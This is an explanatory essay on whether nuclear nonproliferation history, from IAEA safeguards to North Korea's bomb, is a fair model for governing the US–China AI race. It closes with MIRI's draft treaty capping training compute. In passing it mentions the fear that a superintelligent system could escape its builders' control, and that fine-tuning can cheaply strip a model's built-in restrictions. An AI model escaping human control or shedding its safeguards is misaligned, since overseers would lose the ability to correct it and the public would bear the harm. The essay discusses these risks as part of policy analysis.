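# Nuclear proliferation as an analogy for the AI race: the United States, China and small-state programmes

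## What the nuclear comparison claims and the terms it uses

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and writers often compare their rivalry with the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. They usually also draw on the history of how nuclear weapons spread to other states. While the superpowers built up their own arsenals, they tried, sometimes together, to stop other states from getting the bomb. Most states that looked into building one gave up or never finished. North Korea is the best-known small state that built one.

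From this history some people draw an inference about AI. The main danger, on this reasoning, is a race between two great powers. Once Washington and Beijing manage their race, smaller states' own efforts to obtain dangerous AI (side programmes, for short) become a lesser problem, which the two powers can contain much as they contained most nuclear programmes. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, come close to stating it, although they think the two technologies differ more than they resemble each other. America and China, they write, lack the absolute monopoly over AI that the superpowers had over nuclear weapons, but they hold most of the world's computing power, and this lets them decide which controls to place on advanced systems. (The superpower monopoly was itself short: Britain tested a bomb in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union.)

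The inference contains three claims:

1. Competition in AI between the United States and China resembles the nuclear arms race closely enough for the history of that race to be a guide.
2. Restraint between the two leaders makes small programmes tractable.
3. Governments can adapt nuclear institutions, such as the treaty against the spread of the bomb and the inspectorate that checks it, to AI.

A person can accept one of these and reject the others. Even if the contest between the United States and China looks nothing like the Cold War, two states that hold most of the AI chips might still be able to shut everyone else out. And even if the two settle their rivalry, they may find that what they want to keep from smaller states is a computer file, which gives inspectors nothing to count.

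### Where the comparison came from

Scholars have compared AI with nuclear technology since at least 2015, but the comparison reached a wide public in May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 22 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two other leaders of the company published the essay *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate founded in 1957. The authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, while companies and open-source projects below that threshold could continue without licences. The three leaders thought that tracking computing power and energy use gave the idea some hope of working.

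Eight days later, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. The statement compares only the size of the risks and does not mention arms races or treaties. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, drew the historical parallel when he called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed.

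The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, is a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb. The new programme would race to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), with multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a top priority rating in defence supply. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

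These uses conflict because an inspectorate is meant to restrain states, whereas the Manhattan Project was meant to build the bomb first. Anyone who thinks the great-power race is the main danger should count a second Manhattan Project as part of that race. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that leaders who describe AI as an arms race intensify the competition by reasoning that a power which falls behind will lose its standing. Vladimir Putin, for example, has likened Russia's AI industry to the Soviet nuclear effort after the 1940s.

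Altman raised the idea of an inspectorate again at a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, according to the Independent on Saturday's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). That September he told the UN Security Council that rival countries had cooperated before over a powerful new technology and should do so again. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports his speech alongside one Donald Trump gave the day before, in which the president rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and promised to keep America's lead over China. Gibbons thought the nuclear comparison had by then prevailed over at least fifty other analogies, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials.

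### The nuclear terms

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms split when slow neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* lists uranium-235 and plutonium-239 as the two most important kinds. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so a state has to enrich it, usually by spinning uranium gas in large numbers of centrifuges. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a state has to make it by irradiating uranium fuel in a reactor, then extract it from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant. Both routes take big plants and specialised equipment, while the basic physics has been public for decades, so governments that want to stop a bomb watch the material.

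Klyman and Piliero describe enrichment to bomb grade and reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, which gives inspectors a clear line to monitor. This slightly oversimplifies, since some reactors burn recycled plutonium and centrifuges that make ordinary reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Still, nuclear power is far easier to distinguish from nuclear weapons than peaceful AI is from harmful AI.

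The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and has been in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. The five states that had tested a device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but promise not to help others acquire any and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of their nuclear material, and in return they have a claim to peaceful nuclear technology.

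The two classes face very different inspections. The five weapon states choose which of their facilities to open, under what the agency calls voluntary offers. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency checks only the items listed in separate agreements there. If the United States and China held the position of the five in an AI treaty of this design, the two strongest programmes would get the lightest scrutiny. The superpowers limited their own arsenals through separate arms-control treaties, which had their own means of checking. People who speak of "the nuclear model" often treat the two kinds of treaty as one.

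IAEA safeguards are a system of bookkeeping checked by independent measurement. A state declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then count fuel assemblies and containers, weigh some, take readings with neutron counters and compare the results with the declared figures, as Nuclear Engineering International explains. Between visits, they rely on seals and surveillance equipment.

The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235. For less enriched uranium it is 75 kg of uranium-235, roughly the amount in 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The agency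 also estimates how long a prepared state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb: 7 to 10 days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months from spent fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. Inspectors have to come more often for materials that take less time to convert.

*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that the agency's figure of 8 kg of plutonium is often misread as the minimum for a bomb or as a precise estimate. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that Moore considers chronically short. The choice of number has therefore become a political matter among member states, even though the regime rests on physics.

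Nuclear material accounting detects when recorded material goes missing, but it is much less effective at finding material that a state never recorded. In the 1990s, after undeclared nuclear activities came to light in some states that already had comprehensive safeguards agreements, the IAEA began to assess each state as a whole. In 1997 it adopted a model additional protocol that requires states to report more.

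### The AI terms

Developers train an AI model by feeding it very large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, until its outputs improve. Training runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics-processing units, and the computing power they supply is called compute. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each unit of text (a token). A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to occupy thousands of advanced chips for weeks. Answering one question with the finished model takes far less compute, but answering millions of questions also requires a large number of chips.

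In the comparison, advanced chips correspond to fissile material, because an advanced model can't be built without them, just as a bomb can't be built without enrichment or reprocessing. Klyman and Piliero put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's compute at more than two-thirds in 2024. The United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips through export controls, which are laws that forbid the sale of listed goods to certain countries or require a licence for it.

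The nuclear comparison fits making a model better than it fits keeping control of one. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without paying for the training. Unlike a stolen bomb, a copied model also stays with its original owner. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's built-in restrictions by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own data.

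A threshold for nuclear material is also likely to stay useful for longer than a threshold in FLOP. The IAEA's significant quantities have stood since 1980 because the amount of plutonium in a bomb does not shrink much from year to year. OpenAI's 2023 essay says the cost of building superintelligence falls each year, so a FLOP limit that catches every dangerous project today may miss some later.

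### Three levels of capability

The term "dangerous AI" covers very different things, and the nuclear comparison fits some of them better than others, so it helps to distinguish three levels.

Military systems are the most familiar. They include drones that find and strike targets with little human help, and software that sifts intelligence and proposes targets. These systems make armed forces more effective. The harm they do depends on the number of weapons, the skill of the army and the war it is fighting, so a small state with good drones is a danger mainly to its neighbours and to forces sent against it. Acquiring such systems involves no single event comparable to a first nuclear test.

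Misuse models are general models that could give serious help to someone planning a cyber or biological attack. The same system that helps a chemist find a drug might help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Gibbons stresses that the harm occurs after the developer releases a model, when people use it maliciously, and nuclear weapons have no counterpart to a public release. The holder need not be a state, and a side programme at this level could consist of stealing or downloading a model and then doing some fine-tuning.

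Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions are loose. OpenAI describes it as dramatically more capable than AGI, while the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission defines AGI itself as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is already close to superintelligence. The first fear is that one state might gain a decisive advantage over all others. The second is that the system might escape its builders' control. At the Security Council in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separated loss of control from the danger of bioterrorists using AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. If either fear is right, a single success by a small programme could affect everyone.

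One system may belong to more than one level, since a model that writes attack code for a criminal can also write it for an army. The levels matter because containment has to meet a different standard at each one. Stopping nine states in ten from acquiring the technology might be a fair result for drones but a disaster for superintelligence.

### What scholars have made of the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of the academic work. Hatz ran keyword searches of two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up the reference lists of what she found. The survey covers 43 works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. It excludes works that discuss the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory,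 works without recommendations, and works that argue for extending existing law to cover particular applications such as AI-enabled weapons.

Hatz sorts comparisons between AI and nuclear technology into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, where researchers study the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activity under international control. The second is international security, where researchers ask how rivals can avoid disaster. One proposal is that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The third is international institutions and agreements, above all the IAEA. Work in the fourth area, the most optimistic, draws lessons for domestic safety rules from the regulation of nuclear power.

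Her central finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Strategists can borrow its vocabulary of deterrence and stability. They can also learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance. An AI proposal that freezes one country's lead may get the same response. The comparison also makes it possible to discuss radical ideas, since governments once seriously considered giving up national control of atomic energy.

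This is a fair defence of the analogy as a tool for thinking, but it is weaker as evidence that the analogy is sound. Hatz selected 43 works that already made use of nuclear history, so they are not a representative sample of expert opinion. Her filter removed general critiques that did not work through a nuclear case, as well as part of the literature on military systems.

Scholars give the three claims less support than the popularity of the nuclear comparison would suggest. They tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, since AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, though they accept that military applications could produce one. Many also doubt that any single nuclear institution could be applied to AI unchanged. They see more promise in controlling inputs, with chips taking the place of uranium. According to one study of nuclear verification,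 checking compliance with an AI treaty might be manageable if it focuses on hardware. The main proponents of that approach concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

Hatz's scheme does not treat side programmes as a separate problem area. It includes them in broader security strategies, such as plans to deny chips to states that stay outside an agreement. The most direct evidence on whether restraint between the leaders makes small programmes manageable is historical and comes from a 2025 study by Boudreaux, which Hatz summarises. Boudreaux argues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. This supports the idea that an understanding between the leaders comes first, but Boudreaux thinks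 a similar basis for AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would be and what each would gain from holding back.

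## North Korea and the record of small nuclear programmes

North Korea began training nuclear specialists in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly with Soviet help. According to Wertz (2018), in *The U.S., North Korea, and Nuclear Diplomacy*, its leader, Kim Il Sung, prepared the way for a weapon in the 1970s. In 1979 the country began building a small reactor at Yongbyon. The reactor ran on natural uranium, so it didn't need an enrichment plant to supply it, and the spent fuel could yield weapons-grade plutonium.

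In 1985, with the reactor nearly finished, North Korea joined the NPT under pressure from Moscow and, indirectly, from Washington. The treaty allowed 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but North Korea took more than six years, and in the meantime it opened a plant for extracting plutonium. It said it would admit inspectors only when the United States removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea. President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of these weapons, which numbered about 100, in September 1991, and North Korea concluded the agreement the following January.

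North Korea's first declaration falsely reported only about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said came from damaged fuel rods reprocessed in 1989. Inspectors found discrepancies suggesting that it had separated much more between 1989 and 1991. In late 1993 American intelligence agencies put the total at about 12 kg, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy, 1985-2022* (2022). That is more than a hundred times the declared amount and one and a half times the IAEA's significant quantity. In February 1993 the IAEA had asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, gave notice in March that it would leave the NPT, and suspended the notice in June just before it took effect.

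The crisis peaked in May 1994, when North Korea began unloading the reactor's fuel with no inspectors present. The Clinton administration was considering heavy sanctions and a military strike when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and brought back the outline of a deal. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze the Yongbyon plants and stopped work on two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised fuel oil, steps towards normal relations, and two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material. The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years. North Korea never completed the two larger reactors, which the CIA had estimated would together make enough plutonium for dozens of weapons a year.

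The deal did not stop North Korea from seeking a second route to the bomb, and by 1998 American intelligence was picking up signs that it wanted to enrich uranium. Its supplier was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s for Pakistan's bomb and later sold the technology abroad through a network of dealers. North Korea had missiles that Pakistan wanted, and in April 1998 the United States imposed sanctions on both countries over missile technology sent to Khan's laboratory. Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf later wrote that Khan had supplied North Korea with nearly two dozen centrifuges. A centrifuge plant is much easier to hide than a reactor. The Americans also looked in the wrong place, inspecting a suspicious underground site at Kumchang-ni in 1999 and 2000 and finding no nuclear activity.

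In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, went to Pyongyang to raise the weapons programmes. Kerr's *North Korea Chronology* records that North Korea called Kelly's approach "high handed and arrogant". American officials said the North Koreans had admitted to the enrichment effort, which North Korea later denied. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006 and had carried out five more tests by September 2017. Kristensen and Korda (2026) write in *World nuclear forces* that, as of January 2026, North Korea had probably assembled around 60 warheads and had enough fissile material for at least 90. They expect the stockpile to grow.

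### Why nobody stopped it

Outsiders knew about the plutonium programme more than a decade before the first test, but military action was unattractive because Seoul lies about 50 km from the border, within range of North Korean artillery. Wertz reports projections of hundreds of thousands of casualties in a full-scale war, or millions if either side used nuclear weapons. North Korea could therefore deter an attack on its nuclear plants before it had a bomb. Few other small states have a rival's capital so close to their border.

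China opposed the programme and voted for several rounds of UN sanctions, but it put North Korea's stability ahead of disarmament because a collapse of the Kim regime could have sent large numbers of refugees across the Chinese border. Beijing did little to enforce the sanctions before 2017. According to *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (Petrovics, 2026), it then changed direction, calling for sanctions relief from 2018 and hindering new measures at the UN. Russia had also helped with the earlier sanctions, but it now relies on North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine and resists pressure on Pyongyang.

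The United States had little trade with North Korea to cut off. Its May 1996 sanctions over missile sales were largely symbolic, the Arms Control Association notes, because a general ban on trade already existed. During the famine of the 1990s, the North Korean government also showed how much hardship it would impose on its people to stay in power.

Both sides implemented the Agreed Framework poorly. The US Congress was reluctant to pay for the fuel oil, so deliveries ran late. The consortium in charge of the light-water reactors signed its main construction contract only in December 1999, five years after the deal. The two governments never opened the diplomatic offices they had promised. Meanwhile, North Korea pursued enrichment. A second attempt, the Six-Party Talks, began in August 2003 among the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States. In 2005 North Korea pledged to give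 up all its nuclear weapons and programmes, but the talks broke down in 2009 over verification and a rocket launch. Donald Trump's meetings with Kim Jong Un in 2018 and 2019 achieved little on disarmament.

Whether a better-kept bargain would have worked depends on what North Korea wanted, and Wertz sorts expert opinion on its aims into three camps. If the programme began as a bargaining chip for an insecure state, the collapse of 2002 was a missed chance. If the leadership trusts only military power, or wants the bomb to coerce South Korea, the deals could only delay the programme. We cannot tell from the record which camp is right, but under all three views, eight years without new plutonium from Yongbyon was a substantial gain.

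### The other programmes

North Korea is an unusual case. More than thirty states have explored nuclear weapons at some point, and most stopped well short of a bomb. Seven other programmes show how differently such efforts have ended:

| State | What it sought | How outsiders found out | What stopped it or failed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A plutonium route through a French-supplied reactor, then secret uranium enrichment | Inspectors uncovered most of the enrichment effort after the 1991 Gulf War | Israel bombed the reactor in 1981; the 1991 war and UN inspectors ended the programme |
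| Libya | Centrifuges and a bomb design from the Khan network | American and British intelligence penetrated the network; a ship seizure in 2003 exposed a delivery | Libya gave everything up in December 2003 in return for an end to its isolation |
| South Africa | Six uranium bombs, which it completed | A Soviet satellite spotted a test site in 1977; the government confessed in 1993 | Its own government dismantled them around 1990 |
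| Taiwan | Plutonium from a research reactor | American intelligence, including an informant inside the programme | American pressure, which closed the reactor in 1988 |
| South Korea | A French reprocessing plant for plutonium, in the 1970s | American intelligence followed its purchases | The United States threatened to reconsider the alliance |
| Pakistan | Enriched uranium, using Khan's centrifuge designs | Western governments traced its purchases in the late 1970s | American sanctions gave way to the war in Afghanistan; Pakistan tested in 1998 |
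| Iran | Uranium enrichment, with early help from the Khan network | An opposition group revealed a secret plant in 2002 | A 2015 deal limited it until the United States left; later attacks damaged its plants |

Routine inspections uncovered little of this secret work. Iraq hid its enrichment programme while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and this was the main reason the agency later widened its methods. Outsiders more often learned of a programme from suspicious purchases, informants and satellite pictures. In most cases they knew enough to act before the state had a weapon, and the outcome depended on how much they would risk to stop the programme.

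Taiwan and South Korea yielded to American pressure because they relied on the United States for their defence and Washington was ready to put that protection in doubt. The United States had leverage over Pakistan too, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 it needed Pakistan as a base for supplying the Afghan resistance. Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said at the time that the United States still objected to the nuclear programme but would set the matter aside for now. The historian Hal Brands cites the remark in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), a set of reviews of recent research on proliferation. China likewise had leverage over North Korea but did not want to accept the consequences of using it.

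The South African case offers some of the best support for the historical inference. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that Soviet satellites had found what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it, and several governments on both sides of the Cold War pressed South Africa not to test. Under this pressure South Africa abandoned the site, but it went on to build its six bombs. It dismantled them when the wars on its borders were ending and white rule was about to end.

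### Iran since 2015

For a few years Iran looked like a success for joint action by the great powers. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany negotiated the 2015 agreement, which capped Iran's enrichment and widened inspections in return for sanctions relief. After Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, Iran exceeded the limits and enriched some of its uranium to 60 per cent, well above the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors use and close to weapons grade.

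Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA soon afterwards. The agency estimated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent just before the attacks. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors could no longer check where this material was.

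SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, counts Iran's fighting with Israel and the United States among six armed conflicts between states in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. The conflict dominated nuclear diplomacy in 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026), disagreements over Iran's nuclear programme and the US-Israeli war on Iran prevented that year's NPT review conference from agreeing a final document.

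Force may have set Iran's programme back by years, but it also gives other governments a reason to want a nuclear weapon. The United States and Israel bombed Iran, which had stayed in the NPT and had no bomb, while nobody has attacked North Korea since it left the treaty and built one. In one of the readings Wertz describes, North Korea's leaders already draw a similar lesson from Libya, where a US-supported uprising overthrew and killed Muammar Gaddafi eight years after he gave up his nuclear programme.

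### Why so few states have the bomb

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Since the NPT came into force in 1970, only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first weapons, and South Africa later gave up its weapons.

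The forecasts are a poor baseline for judging policy because they rested largely on which countries could build a bomb, and many that could turned out not to want one. Weak demand and efforts to stop the spread therefore both kept the number of nuclear-armed states low, though scholars disagree about how much each contributed.

The theory closest to the inference about AI comes from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They start from two older accounts of the NPT. In one, the treaty is a grand bargain which most states join willingly. In the other it is a cartel, in which the superpowers force everyone else to go without. Coe and Vaynman argue that it works only as a combination of the two:

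1. Most states prefer a world where nobody new gets the bomb to one where everybody does, but they will hold back only if they expect their rivals to do the same.
2. A few want the bomb regardless. If these spoilers succeed, the restraint of the others may unravel.
3. The superpowers therefore have to coerce the spoilers. Each needs the other to join in, partly to share the cost and partly because a superpower that restrained only its own allies would leave its rival with an advantage.
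4. They can afford to do this because the spoilers are few.

On this account, the superpowers accepted the idea in the 1960s because they had seen nuclear weapons strain their own alliances. France had become a difficult ally within NATO, and China was quarrelling with Moscow. Coe and Vaynman tested the argument with archival documents and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states stayed out of the treaty or broke it. They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation.

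Leopoldo Nuti, a historian of the Cold War, accepts that the superpowers colluded but doubts Coe and Vaynman's explanation. In his review for Maddux, he argues that the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States was decisive. Once each side could devastate the other, both needed to stabilise Europe, and Moscow worried far more about a West German bomb than about a Chinese one. Nuti thinks that larger strategic aims took priority whenever nonproliferation clashed with them. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a few bad experiences with newly armed allies might persuade two rivals to cooperate, whereas on Nuti's account, as on Boudreaux's, the rivals must first be vulnerable to each other.

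Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, gives more of the credit to the United States alone. He argues that since 1945 Washington has gone to extraordinary lengths to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons to friends as well as enemies, using treaties, alliances, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action. Taiwan and South Korea fit this account well, since Washington stopped both without Soviet help, but Pakistan fits it less well. Coe, by contrast, says in an H-Diplo/ISSF debate that Nicholas Miller, another scholar of American policy, neglects the Soviet Union's role.

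The two theories differ on how many powers must take part in containment. If one dominant state can contain small programmes largely on its own, it does not need a deal with its rival. Soviet pressure helped bring North Korea into the NPT, and Soviet satellites found the South African site, so the strongest version of the American account is hard to defend. Still, in many of the clearest successes, a superpower was restraining its own client and could act alone.

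In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that sanctions are more effective than their record suggests, because the record leaves out the states they deterred. States under sanctions rarely give in. But once the United States had made the threat of sanctions credible in the 1970s, most states that depended on American trade or aid did not start a nuclear programme, so they were never sanctioned. The states that were sanctioned either expected to get away with it or, like North Korea, had little to lose. Sanctions are therefore likely to work best on states with close ties to the powers imposing them.

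Whether a state builds nuclear weapons depends on its motives as well as on the controls it faces. The political scientist Scott Sagan set out three models of these motives in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996). A state may want a bomb to counter a threat, because a domestic coalition of scientists, officers and politicians pushes for one, or because it sees the weapon as a mark of modernity and standing. An agreement between the leading powers mostly affects the first motive, which it can strengthen as well as weaken.

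### Whether the history supports the inference

The superpowers cooperated on nonproliferation during their own arms race. They concluded the NPT in 1968, when the Soviet arsenal was growing fast, and the world's stock of warheads kept rising until the mid-1980s. Petrovics, who wants the United States, Russia and China to revive this cooperation, points out that the superpowers reached many of their agreements despite deep distrust and even active conflict. This suggests that two rivals can act together against small-state programmes before they have ended their own race. That is encouraging for similar cooperation over AI, because it requires less of the rivals than the inference assumes.

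The inference fits the period after the Cold War less well, because better relations between the main rivals did not stop other states from testing nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia were on far better terms than during the Cold War when India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and when North Korea tested in 2006. By 2006, the United States, Russia and China had spent three years in the same talks trying to disarm North Korea.

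Calm between great powers can give an abandoned client state a stronger reason to arm, as it did in North Korea. Many states without nuclear weapons had a superpower as protector and could do without a bomb as long as they trusted that protection (Carnegie Endowment 2010). North Korea lost much of its protection around 1990. Moscow and Beijing opened diplomatic relations with Seoul and ended the subsidised trade on which the North depended, and the North's economy collapsed. According to Wertz, the nuclear programme then became more important to Pyongyang, both as a possible deterrent and as leverage.

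The same years also brought successes. South Africa disarmed, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil, and Libya abandoned its programme. In 1995 the United States persuaded the NPT's members to make the treaty permanent, something *A Subtle Call to Greatness* says the two Cold War superpowers could not have done together. These successes came when one power dominated, so they are weak evidence of what an agreement between two equals would achieve.

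The cases are few and varied, so no single cause can explain them all. Still, tension between the leading powers predicts the outcomes poorly. A better predictor is whether the state with the most leverage over a programme was willing to use it. For North Korea that state was increasingly China, and good relations with Washington did not change what China stood to lose if its neighbour collapsed.

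### The regime in 2026

Great-power cooperation on nuclear weapons has since weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Kristensen and Korda report that all nine nuclear-armed states strengthened their arsenals in 2025. They estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, about 20 more than a year earlier, and that the United States and Russia still held about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads.

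The NPT's members meet every five years or so to review the treaty. Their latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats who said the American delegation insisted on wording that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that wording and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks about disarmament. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015, and Russia did so in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying.

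The treaty still binds its members after a failed conference. No state other than North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and no new state has acquired the bomb since 2006. *Durable Institution Under Fire* credits the NPT with much success when there were two superpowers and then one, but warns that a world of several competing powers could destabilise it. The early signs of this are mostly among American allies. Petrovics reports that discussion of an independent nuclear capability has grown in Japan and South Korea in response to China's build-up and North Korea's arsenal. Both countries have the industry to move much faster than North Korea, which took 27 years from starting work on its reactor to its first test.

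## The view that a US–China agreement would make small programmes manageable

North Korea got nuclear weapons partly because China, the country with the most leverage over it, feared the regime's collapse more than its weapons. Supporters of a US–China AI agreement think it would change this kind of calculation, because a government that had stopped its own most dangerous AI projects would have little reason to protect a client that was still running one.

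An agreement that bound only the United States and China would also cover about nine-tenths of the world's present AI compute. The Paris Peace Forum's *A blueprint for multinational advanced AI development* puts the American share at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5, which leaves about 5 per cent for everyone else. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) gives a similar figure for the United States. It also cites an estimate that the EU's planned AI data centres and France's own projects will together supply perhaps 2 per cent of the world's compute once they come online in 2027.

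The supply of new chips is just as concentrated. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. China is the only country trying to build the whole supply chain itself, so its membership matters beyond its 15 per cent share. If China joined the agreement, a small state that Nvidia refused to supply would have no other source of advanced chips in large numbers.

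Rich American allies would be best placed to carry on developing advanced AI. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that European and other middle powers could produce frontier models within a few years by pooling their compute, though keeping up with the leaders would probably take much more investment. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This weakens the claim that a deal between two governments would remove every capable project. But most of these countries depend heavily on trade with one or both of the leaders, and supporters of a deal think they would join.

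### The MIRI agreement

The most detailed version of this view comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty and comment on each article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They believe that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system pursue the goals its builders intend, a problem researchers call alignment. They want to stop anyone from building such a system until the problem is solved, which they think could take decades.

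Proponents of this view think a pause by the United States and China alone would not be enough. They estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They want a US–China agreement to create a coalition strong enough to stop everyone else.

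The United States and China would be the first members of the proposed agreement's Executive Council, which would act by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body under the Council would track chips, inspect sites and propose changes to the limits. Taiwan is an awkward case because China claims it and it makes most of the world's AI chips. Under the proposal, Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does with the IAEA.

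The central rules concern the size of training runs. The last column of the table shows how long each would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their top speed in a low-precision format:

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and it may use only listed techniques | 7 days to 2 years |
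| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | More than 2 years |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same possible exceptions | More than 10 weeks |

The ban would have covered many models that existed in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. People could keep using the older models but could not improve them much.

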